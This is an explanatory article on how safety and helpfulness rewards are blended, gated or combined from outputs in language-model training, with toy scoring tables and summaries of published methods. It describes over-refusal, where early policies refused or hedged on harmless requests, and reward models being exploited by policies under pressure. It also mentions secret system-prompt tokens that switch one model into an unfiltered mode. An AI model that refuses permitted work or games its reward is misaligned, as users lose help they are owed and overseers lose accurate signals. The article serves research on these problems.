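# Switching between safety and helpfulness objectives or blending them in AI safety training

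## Two aims and the ways to combine them

Developers train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be helpful and safe. Helpfulness means doing what the user asks, accurately and in full, and safety means withholding content that could do serious harm. The two aims agree on most requests, since correct code or a good recipe is both useful and harmless. When they conflict, the training method determines how much each aim counts. A developer can apply one fixed mixture of the two to every request, choose the aim that fits each request, or score every response for both aims and let a bad safety score cancel the credit for being helpful. Psychologists have long studied a related problem in people, who must also stay on one task or switch between several, and their models offer predictions about where each method should fail.

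### From preference scores to behaviour

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Predicting text is not enough to make it an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Meta model at this stage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush, followed by unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

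Developers first correct this by having the model imitate good answers. Then they turn to preferences. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons a second network, the reward model, learns to give any response a number. The gap between two numbers predicts how often people would choose one response over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

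Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives response A about a 73% chance.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts. It is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule for assigning probabilities to responses. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person needs to read these answers, so the process can run at scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training with about half a million prompts, most of them written by another model. It is an early account from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

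The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find its errors. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and graded it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then parted, with the reward model used in training giving the higher marks. To limit such drift, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

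maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and π_ref is the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, and a small β lets it move further to increase reward. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparison pairs. The same choice about how to combine two aims arises with these methods.

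### Why the aims pull apart

Bai and colleagues had paid workers compare model responses in two separate tasks. In one, workers asked for help with writing, questions or plans and picked the more helpful response. In the other, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, which the training then counted as the worse one. A reward model trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned preferences that were often wrong for the other task. A refusal, for instance, is a decent reply to someone planning a bank robbery but a terrible one to someone who wants a letter edited.

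A reward model trained on both sets learned to judge both kinds of conversation, but the problem returned during reinforcement learning. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging therapy on users who expressed even slight displeasure. This is over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging on requests that a model could safely answer. Bai and colleagues attributed it to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognising them and declining, which is easier than being useful, so the policies learned to decline faster than they learned to help. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem.

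*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict at the level of single training steps. Each step moves the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which an objective improves fastest. When the gradients for helpfulness and safety point in opposite directions, no step improves both, and a weighted sum favours whichever aim carries more weight. Even when a step would improve both, the weighted sum can miss it. How often the gradients conflict depends on how well the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The aims conflict if a change makes refusals more likely on all requests, but they need not if it does so only on harmful ones.

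The awkward cases are dual-use prompts, which have legitimate uses but whose detailed answers could also help someone do harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which either a fireworks crew or a bomber might make. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused a blunter request for the same information.

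### Three ways to combine two scores

Let h be a response's helpfulness score and s its safety score, both between 0 and 1. The fixed blend rewards

r = w·h + (1 − w)·s

with the same weight w on every prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting with twice as much weight on safety as on helpfulness, on the ground that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. Leaving aside a smaller term for formatting, that puts w at one third. The guide also names the scheme's weakness, that enough helpfulness can outweigh a safety failure. Weights mean little unless the scores share a scale, so it recommends normalising each score before adding them.

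Current systems lean further towards safety. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text to ask clarifying questions, gives safety a weight of 1.0 and helpfulness 0.2, so w is about 0.17 when only those two terms are counted. It also subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a harmless input. This penalty works only if someone has already labelled the harmless inputs, so even this blend uses a little knowledge of context. Changing the weight also does not adjust behaviour smoothly. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) varied the balance between the two rewards from one extreme to the other and found that too much emphasis on helpfulness disrupted a learned pattern of refusing first and explaining afterwards. The model then neither provided the useful content nor kept to the safety limits properly.

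A context gate lets the weight depend on the prompt x:

r = w(x)·h + (1 − w(x))·s

When w(x) is 0, only safety counts, and when it is 1, only helpfulness counts. Values in between blend the two, giving a softer gate. An input's mode is the objective or behaviour applied to it. Mode misclassification means choosing the safety mode for a harmless request or the helpfulness mode for a harmful one.

An output-based objective scores every response for both helpfulness (h) and safety (s), but s limits how much reward a response can get for h. Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores, r = h·s, in safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. A response with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good h if it points the user to something useful and safe. Other versions set a minimum for s or let a low s override h. None of these methods requires deciding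 beforehand whether the prompt is harmful.

### Where a selection can sit

The formula for the gate puts the selection in the reward, which is one of four places it can go. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, training on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to draw refusals. On the harmful prompts, the reward depended on the safety of the final answer and of the written reasoning before it, with extra credit for recognising the harm early. On the harmless prompts, it depended on not refusing. Their 8-billion-parameter model's safety score under attack rose from 87.9 to 97.4, and its helpfulness score on a set of hard harmless prompts rose from 67.6 to 91.2. A 14-billion-parameter model gained more in safety but lost one point on the same helpfulness test. When Zhou and colleagues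 compared versions of the reward, they varied the harmful-prompt half and kept the split, so the gate's own contribution remains unknown. After training, the model also has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt without labels.

Selection can also happen in the model's weights. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, trained two small sets of add-on weights for one base model, a safety expert and a helpfulness expert. A router, itself a small network, reads the model's internal state and sets how much each expert adds to the layer's output:

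output = W₀e + a·ΔW_s e + b·ΔW_h e

where e is the incoming signal, W₀ the original weights, ΔW_s and ΔW_h the experts' additions, and a and b shares between 0 and 1. The shares need not sum to 1, so both experts can be fully active at once. To train the router, Qi and colleagues took pairs of responses and marked the more helpful one as the winner if its safety score cleared a threshold, and as the loser otherwise. A further term in the loss pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1, which makes helpfulness the default and leaves the safety expert to come in where the data call for it.

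When an instruction or token switches between the objectives, the choice belongs to the operator who writes the system prompt, the hidden text placed ahead of the conversation. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated three replies to each sensitive prompt: a safe and constructive one, an unfiltered one and a flat refusal. They trained a single model on all three, pairing each type of reply with its own random string in the system prompt. The string then selects the behaviour, and the model does not judge which mode is right. An operator might insert the refusal string whenever a separate filter flags a request as risky, and reserve the unfiltered string for internal testing. The safety of this arrangement depends on keeping the strings secret.

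The last place to combine the two aims is outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company had tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests; they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The arrangement continues in Fable 5.2, where, according to Anthropic's help page, classifiers check every request and some blocked requests get no substitute answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router with a different purpose, sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. An outside gate is practical because a company can adjust it in an afternoon without retraining anything, but it does not change the behaviour of the model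 behind it.

### One weight for two prompts

This small example uses invented scores to show how the schemes differ. Prompt A is harmful, so the model should refuse it. Prompt B sounds alarming but is harmless, so the model should answer it fully. The last three columns give the fixed blend's reward at three weights.

| Prompt and response | h | s | w = 0.30 | w = 0.46 | w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
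| A, full answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| A, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| B, full answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On prompt A, the refusal earns 1 − 0.9w and the full answer 0.3 + 0.7w, so refusing scores higher only if the helpfulness weight w is below 0.4375. On prompt B, the full answer earns 0.5 + 0.5w and the hedged one 1 − 0.5w, so answering fully scores higher only if w is above 0.5. No single weight gets both prompts right. At 0.30, the blend correctly refuses A but hedges on B. At 0.60, it correctly answers B but also answers A, which it should refuse. Weights between 0.4375 and 0.5 are the worst, because the blend then answers A and hedges on B, getting both wrong.

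A correct gate sets w to 0 on A, where the refusal wins by 1.0 to 0.3, and to 1 on B, where the full answer wins by 1.0 to 0.5. A gate that misclassifies both prompts gives the harmful answer to A and a hedged answer to B, which is harmless.

The example favours the gate because it assumes the gate's label is correct, while real gates sometimes make errors, and because the safety scorer gives B's full answer only 0.5 although nothing about B is dangerous. If that score were 0.8, any weight between about 0.29 and 0.4375 would work for both prompts, because the scores themselves would reflect the context. The output-based results depend on the rule used. The plain product picks the harmful answer on A, by 0.3 to 0.1, and ties on B, but rejecting any response with s below 0.4 and then taking the most helpful one gets both right.

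Supporters of a fixed blend argue that one objective with well-designed scores can teach a model to treat different requests differently, without a separate switch that could fail. Supporters of a context gate argue that some requests call for different objectives, and that selecting one is better than using a mixture that serves neither well. Supporters of an output-based objective argue that harm lies in what the model produces, so training should judge the response rather than rely entirely on a guess about the request.

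## The case for one blended objective

A single wrong label can make a context gate fail completely. If the gate labels a harmful prompt harmless, the reward excludes safety and the highest score goes to the most helpful answer, which on such a prompt is also the most dangerous. In a fixed blend, safety has the same weight on every prompt. On prompt A above, with w = 0.30, the refusal scores 0.73 and the full answer 0.51, and the safety scorer would have to overrate the full answer's safety by more than 0.31 to reverse the order.

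Misleading wording in a prompt may get past a safety scorer as well as a gate, but the scorer also evaluates the response, and working instructions for a poison look dangerous however innocent the question sounded. A blend also needs no labelled prompts and no second component to maintain. *SAW* (2026), which proposes changing the weights during training, calls fixed weighted sums the prevailing practice. Training for the same safety behaviour in every context may also leave fewer conditions in which bad behaviour goes untested.

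### One exchange rate on every prompt

Some prompts call for more caution than others. Defenders of the blend argue that fixed weights can accommodate this, because h and s score a response to a particular prompt. A paragraph explaining which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed might score 0.9 for safety after a question about what to keep apart under the sink, and 0.2 after a question about hurting a flatmate.

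The mathematics of training makes this precise. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, rewrite the training objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. Now compare two responses to the same prompt, where Δh and Δs are the differences in their scores:

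π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((w·Δh + (1 − w)·Δs)/β)

Z(x) cancels, as would any other term that depends only on the prompt. A scorer that subtracts 0.3 from the score of every response to an alarming prompt therefore changes nothing. To have an effect, it must score responses to the same prompt differently.

With weight w, training favours the more helpful of two responses only if its gain in h, divided by its loss in s, exceeds (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.4, a response must gain more than 1.5 points of helpfulness for each point of safety it loses, and at w = 0.6 it must gain more than about 0.67. This threshold is the same on every prompt, which explains the trouble with prompts A and B. A full answer to A gains 0.9 of helpfulness and loses 0.7 of safety, a ratio of about 1.29. A full answer to B gains 0.5 and loses 0.5, a ratio of 1. The blend should reject the full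 answer to A and accept the one to B, but any threshold low enough to accept B's answer also accepts A's. The safety score of 0.8 considered earlier for B's full answer solves the problem by raising its ratio to 2.5.

In principle, a fixed blend can always reproduce a gated reward if its scores are rescaled for each prompt. If h and s are the helpfulness and safety scores, and w(x) is the weight the gate gives to helpfulness on prompt x, the gated reward w(x)·h + (1 − w(x))·s equals a blend with fixed weight w of the rescaled scores h·w(x)/w and s·(1 − w(x))/(1 − w). But a scorer that rescales this way contains a gate, and it can misclassify a prompt just as a separate gate can. The blend then has a more modest advantage, which is that the scorer learns from comparisons of whole responses and its assessment of the prompt can be a matter of degree.

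*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) derives another way to describe the same optimum. Leaving out an extra penalty term that the paper adds, the blended policy is proportional to π_h^w · π_s^(1−w), where π_h and π_s are the policies that training on helpfulness alone and safety alone would produce. A response therefore needs a fair probability under both policies to be likely under the blend. With equal weights, a response with a probability of 1 in 2 under π_h and 1 in a million under π_s ends up at about 0.0007 before rescaling, so a low enough probability under the safety policy nearly rules a response out.

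These formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value, a one-point lead in reward would eventually multiply a response's odds by e^1000, but real training stops long before then.

Some training algorithms also change the exchange rate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common one, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the developer adds the two weighted scores first, the exchange rate stays the same, but GRPO can't distinguish responses with equal sums, as *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves. At w = 0.4, a response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.4 scores 0.60, and so does one with h = 0.3 and s = 0.8. *GDPO* (2026) keeps such responses distinct by normalising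 each score separately before adding them, but this makes the exchange rate vary from prompt to prompt. For example, if responses to a harmless question have a standard deviation of 0.3 in helpfulness and 0.02 in safety, a point of safety counts fifteen times more, relative to helpfulness, than the weights prescribe, so training responds strongly to tiny safety differences on a question where safety hardly matters.

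### Answers between full help and refusal

The blend looks best on dual-use prompts, where the right response often lies between a full answer and a refusal. Prompt C is an example, again with invented scores. A full answer gives operational detail, a partial answer explains the principles and precautions, and a refusal gives no information.

| Response to prompt C | h | s | Blend, w = 0.4 | Blend, w = 0.6 | Gate on safety | Gate on helpfulness |
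|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The partial answer scores highest at both weights, and at any other weight between about 0.17 and 0.64, so a developer doesn't need to set w precisely to get the sensible response. A hard gate cannot produce this response, because it selects the refusal in one mode and the full answer in the other. A soft gate could produce it by choosing a weight in the same range for this prompt, but it would be blending the two objectives to do so.

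The KL penalty leaves some probability on every response, so the optimal policy sometimes gives one other than the winning response. If the starting model assigns equal probability to all three responses and β is 0.1, the optimal policy at w = 0.6 gives the partial answer 57% of the time and the full answer 38%. At w = 0.4, it gives the partial answer 76% of the time and the full answer 6%. Someone seeking the full answer can ask again, so the choice of weight matters more than the table suggests.

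### What reward models learned from mixtures

Bai and colleagues provided early evidence that scores can reflect context. They trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The worse-than-chance results described above came from the models trained on only one kind of comparison. Among the models trained on mixtures, the exact proportions mattered less as model size increased. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

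They suggested that the reward models might first classify a conversation and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models might be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They measured how far a prompt's internal activations in the 52-billion-parameter model were from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Even though the method used no harmful examples, a random hostile prompt was farther away than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised the figure to 94%.

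So a large model holds much of the information a gate would need, and a reward model can use it without a separate component. But the test was easy, because the two sets of prompts came from workers with opposite instructions, and tone alone may often have distinguished them. Dual-use prompts lack that clue. Accuracy also measures only whether the reward model ranks two responses correctly, while the exchange rate depends on how far apart it scores them. Good accuracy on both aims also doesn't rule out interference between them inside a jointly trained reward model.

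### Blending under conflict

Two papers from 2026 try to improve blended training when the aims conflict, one by changing the training steps and the other by changing the prompts. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, keeps the weights fixed. It computes a DPO loss for each aim and adds the gradients in the chosen proportions, then searches near that sum for a direction that does more for whichever aim is improving least. A cap stops either aim from counting for more in this correction than its chosen weight, which protects the developer's priorities. Chen and colleagues proved that any point where the training settles is a critical point of the original weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. A plain fixed blend seeks the same kind of point, but RACO takes a different route to it.

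They trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on safety-related comparisons. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, then judged RACO's results against those of two other weighted methods. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight match-ups, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At equal weights, it fell slightly below 50% in three of the eight. The correction seems to help most when the weights heavily favor helpfulness, where a plain sum would neglect safety.

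Their sample outputs also illustrate the arguments above. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, one model refused outright to write a sexually explicit scene but gave friendly, practical advice to someone who had accidentally kicked a classmate, so a single weight produced both a refusal and a full answer without a gate. With equal weights, the model still declined the explicit scene but offered to write a romantic one, much like the partial answer to prompt C. These examples are hand-picked, and neither prompt is hard to classify.

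Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute much of the trade-off to the training prompts. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt and scored them for safety and helpfulness. On prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more did not raise the ceiling. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, there may be no response that is both safe and very useful, so training on it teaches refusal however the two objectives are weighted. When they trained a Llama 3 model on safety and helpfulness data together, its harmlessness rate exceeded 99%, but judges preferred its answers to the starting model's only 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 68% after training on helpfulness alone.

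MORA finds prompts that draw unhelpful responses and uses a language model to merge each with a different kind of request, so that a good response must be both harmless and helpful. In the training data, 5,856 such examples replaced the pure safety data. In a test with a different helpfulness dataset, ordinary DPO on the mixed data scored 56.2% for harmlessness and 71.1% for helpfulness, while MORA scored 96.5% and 79.1%. The strongest competing methods scored 94% to 95% for harmlessness but only 69% to 70% for helpfulness.

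This large gain suggests that developers may attribute problems in their data to the weights. Blending does not account for all of the gain, however, because MORA also uses an output-based rule to build its training pairs, choosing the most helpful response that passes the safety check as the winner. The tests also used openly harmful requests for safety and general instructions for helpfulness, leaving out the dual-use prompts for which a middle answer matters most.

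Liang and colleagues criticise the weighted sum for two familiar problems, conflict within each update and mismatched scales. Their method, PRISM, trains a policy for each aim, plus one that represents failure on any aim, and combines their outputs token by token. On a set of safety-related prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a plain weighted sum scored 4.79 for usefulness and 6.34 for harmlessness. Training on the product of the scores gave identical figures, and PRISM gave 4.86 and 6.36. PRISM's advantage was larger on general instructions, where it scored 3.17 and 3.65 and the sum scored 3.03 and 3.49. Like the sum, PRISM uses the same weights on every prompt, so these results favour a better way to blend the aims but don't support a gate.

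### Answers that no weight selects

The classic mathematical objection to weighted sums is that they can miss options on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot improve on one aim without losing on the other. Suppose the only partial answer to prompt C were a clumsier one, with h = 0.6 and s = 0.5. It is more helpful than the refusal and safer than the full answer, so it lies on the frontier. Yet it beats the refusal only if w is above 0.5, and it beats the full answer only if w is below about 0.43. No weight meets both conditions, because on a graph of h against s the partial answer lies below the straight line joining the other two responses.

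*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the effect in small simulated environments. A learner using weighted sums failed to find solutions where the frontier curves inward, across eleven weight settings. An algorithm that tracked the whole frontier found most of them.

The standard reply is that language models sample their responses at random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that when policies can randomise, the achievable average scores form a convex shape, one without dents, and weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. They also give an example in which weighted sums miss some of the frontier when policies must always make the same choice. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, extend the first result to language models, assuming that the model can represent every possible distribution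 over responses and that training finds the optimum for each weight. They consider these conditions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a network that must handle all prompts with the same parameters.

On prompt C, a policy that gives the full answer five times in nine and refuses otherwise averages 0.6 for helpfulness and about 0.56 for safety. It matches the clumsy partial answer on helpfulness and beats it on safety. Once the policy can randomise, the partial answer is therefore no longer on the frontier, and the blended objective loses nothing by not selecting it.

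But under the mixture, five users in nine get the full, dangerous answer, with a safety score of 0.2, and the other four get nothing useful. The partial answer would have given all nine a response that scores 0.5. If harm comes from the worst responses, or if anyone can ask repeatedly until they get the full answer, the mixture may be much worse than its average implies.

The same problem arises across prompts. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in the decision problems it studies, a policy can move along an edge between two neighbouring corners of the frontier by randomising in just one situation. If each situation is a prompt, a model could reach a target average by randomising on one prompt, possibly the most dangerous, and behaving consistently on all the others. A policy on the frontier is efficient overall,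 but that doesn't determine which prompts carry the risk.

Weights also give poor control when the trade-off between the two aims is a straight line. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on the two aims and the other 0.8 and 0.2. At equal weights every mixture of the two earns 0.5, and at any other weight the best policy always chooses the action that scores higher on the more heavily weighted aim. A KL penalty smooths this jump by making one particular mixture optimal at each weight, but it changes only how often each action is chosen, so each response is still one extreme or the other.

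A different scoring rule can select options in the dent. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues favour, measures how far an option falls short of the best possible score on each aim, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If it is applied to single responses, with equal weights and a best score of 1 on each aim, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for the full answer, 0.9 for the refusal and 0.5 for the clumsy partial answer, so the rule selects the partial answer. It needs no gate, but it gives up the fixed exchange rate, because extra helpfulness doesn't improve the score while safety is the larger shortfall. Safe RLHF, a method that limits harm instead of giving it a fixed weight, departs from the blend in a similar way, and its developers tested it directly against fixed weights.

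## The case for selecting the objective by context

Some requests can lead to far more harm than others. A full answer to a question about growing a pathogen might contribute to many deaths, which is not a risk with an algebra question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore call fixed weights on the objectives too rigid. They would weight safety heavily on prompts that easily draw unsafe responses and lightly on mathematics, where helpfulness should matter most.

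A short calculation supports them. Suppose an answer is worth b to an honest user, a share p of the people who send the request would misuse the answer, and each misuse does harm H. Answering beats refusing only if

(1 − p)·b > p·H

Suppose one misuse of an answer does as much harm as the answer does good for 1,000 honest users. If one sender in 100,000 would misuse it, the expected harm per request is a hundredth of the benefit to an honest user, and the model should answer. If one sender in 100 would, the expected harm is ten times that benefit, and the model should refuse. The share of senders who would misuse the answer depends on the request, so the right trade-off between helpfulness and safety can change from one prompt to the next even when the response stays the same.

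A fixed blend can respond to p and H only through its safety scores, and scores learned from comparisons may not reflect them. In the formula that links scores to preferences, the gap between two scores depends on how often raters agree. If 99% of raters find one reply more insulting than another, the two safety scores differ by about 4.6 points. The gap is the same if 99% judge a bomb recipe less safe than a refusal, although the recipe could do much more harm. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial remedy, which Meta used for its chat models of that year. Raters said how much better the preferred response was, and the reward model learned to leave a wider gap when the preference was strong. But each rater still compared two replies to one prompt, so the procedure never compared the harm of an insult with the harm of a bomb recipe.

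A context gate can supply that comparison between prompts, and the gate doesn't have to be precise. No single weight worked for both the harmful prompt A and the harmless prompt B in the earlier example, but a gate that chose 0.4 for A and 0.55 for B would get both right. The two weights need to differ by only slightly more than 0.06.

The other part of the argument is that the two aims should be learned separately, because when one network learns both, each training step for safety changes parameters that helpfulness also depends on. Touvron and colleagues thought this tension might interfere with training a single reward model, which would have to pick the better response and also detect whether the prompt was an attack, so they trained two. On safety comparisons where raters strongly preferred one response, the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.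 On helpfulness comparisons with a similarly strong preference, the helpfulness model agreed 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%.

These figures only partly support specialisation. The helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model did, and each was trained on some of the other's data. About a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, and including this data made the model more accurate on pairs where both responses were safe.

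### A rule for which score counts

During reinforcement learning, the developers of Llama 2 combined the two models' scores with a piecewise rule. They had tagged the training prompts that might draw unsafe responses. For a response with safety score s and helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, the reward was:

r = s, if the prompt has a safety tag or s < 0.15

r = h, otherwise

The tag determines which objective applies, except that a response to an untagged prompt receives its safety score as the reward if that score is very low. This exception makes the rule partly output-based, although the threshold identified only 55% of the unsafe responses in a test. The developers then spread out the rewards with the logit function, log(r/(1 − r)), which turns 0.98 and 0.99 into about 3.9 and 4.6. Finally, they standardised the results to keep training stable and balance the rewards against the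 KL penalty.

The rule gets prompts A and B right if only A is tagged, as any correct gate would. If A is not tagged, the harmful full answer clears the threshold with a safety score of 0.3 and wins by 1.0 to 0.1.

A lower safety score would not necessarily correct this mistake. If the harmful answer scored 0.12 for safety, its reward would be 0.12, still higher than the refusal's reward of 0.1, which is its helpfulness score. The rule compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score, though the two come from different models, and the later stretching does not change which is higher. The threshold therefore helps on untagged prompts only if some safe reply scores reasonably well for helpfulness.

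### Weights computed from the prompt

Llama 2's gate had two settings, and developers had to supply the tags. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learns a graded weighting from data. It first predicts 19 separate ratings for a response, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and produces one number z for each rating. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings:

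g_i(x) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x)·r_i(x, y)

One point of safety counts as much as e^(z_s − z_i) points of any other rating i, which is the ratio of their weights. Raising z_s by one therefore makes a point of safety count about 2.7 times as much relative to every other rating. Because a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, safety has some influence even on a prompt about algebra, whereas Llama 2's rule uses the safety score only if the prompt is tagged or the response falls below the threshold.

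Most of the ratings rise with the length of the response, so adding them with positive weights cannot cancel the bias toward longer responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation with length on a reference dataset.

The gate was trained on pairs of responses from ten preference datasets while the rest of the model stayed frozen. It learned the weights that best predicted which response people or other graders had preferred. Nobody had to label prompts as risky, which answers one of the complaints against context gates.

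On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model that supplied its starting weights scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM was more accurate than the ordinary model on safety questions (92.2% versus 87.8%) and reasoning questions (97.3% versus 86.4%), but less accurate on easy chat questions (96.9% versus 99.4%). These results don't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings that the ordinary model lacked, and the benchmark comparison includes no version of ArmoRM with fixed weights in place of the gate. Wang and colleagues also did not train a language model using ArmoRM's scores.

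Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) took that step in *Pragma-VL*, with models that handle images as well as text. They argue that a fixed balance between safety and helpfulness can make such models refuse ordinary questions, and can also let a harmless-looking question through when the danger lies in the accompanying picture. A gate must therefore assess the question and picture together, because each may look harmless alone.

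The training dataset, PragmaSafe, has 122,961 items, of which 52,576 come from general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science. Six models wrote responses to each question. GPT-4o then scored every response for helpfulness and harmlessness, from −2 to 2, and chose one of five pairs of weights for helpfulness and safety. Its instructions were to put full weight on helpfulness for a completely harmless query, full weight on safety for an explicitly dangerous one, and equal weight on both for a grey area where the helpful responses were risky and the safe ones useless. The resulting weights vary a good deal by subject, with safety averaging 0.72 on hacking questions but 0.38 on questions about discriminatory depictions.

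GPT-4o repeated each annotation five times, and Wen and colleagues used the disagreements to adjust the weights. If the chosen weights favoured helpfulness and the five safety scores varied more than the five helpfulness scores, the adjustment moved the weights towards helpfulness alone. They reasoned that the aim with more consistent scores deserves more trust. This seems doubtful for safety, because the scores may vary when a response is borderline, which is a poor reason to give safety less weight.

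The reward model has three output heads on one shared network. Two predict the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and the third predicts their weighted total. The third head learns the weights from its labels, so no separate gate remains after training, and this head alone supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In practice, this is the context-sensitive scorer that defenders of the fixed blend describe, except that it learned from explicit context labels.

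Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of training the heads, and their results count against strict separation. They either trained the helpfulness and harmlessness heads first, froze them and taught another small network to combine their outputs, or trained all three together. Joint training raised accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 87.9% to 92.6%, on helpfulness comparisons from 92.6% to 94.6% and on the weighted total from 85.5% to 96.3%. According to a supporting theorem, joint training gives lower error because each related task adds information about the shared parameters. But the theorem assumes that one true set of parameters fits all the tasks, so it doesn't cover interference, which arises when two tasks need different values for the same parameters.

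Before reinforcement learning, the image encoder learned to group pictures by risk, and the whole model learned to describe those risks. The finished system, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, beat its starting model in 87.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 87.9% of harmlessness comparisons on SPA-VL, a safety test for vision-language models. DPO on the same PragmaSafe data reached 52.5% and 78.9%. Safe RLHF-V, a constrained method, reached 45.1% and 61.5% using the same reward models and the best of four limits on harm. A separate set of attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time against the starting model and 31.7% against the finished system. On a visual mathematics test, the finished system scored 67.2%, close to the starting model's 67.8%, while DPO lowered the score to 52.4%.

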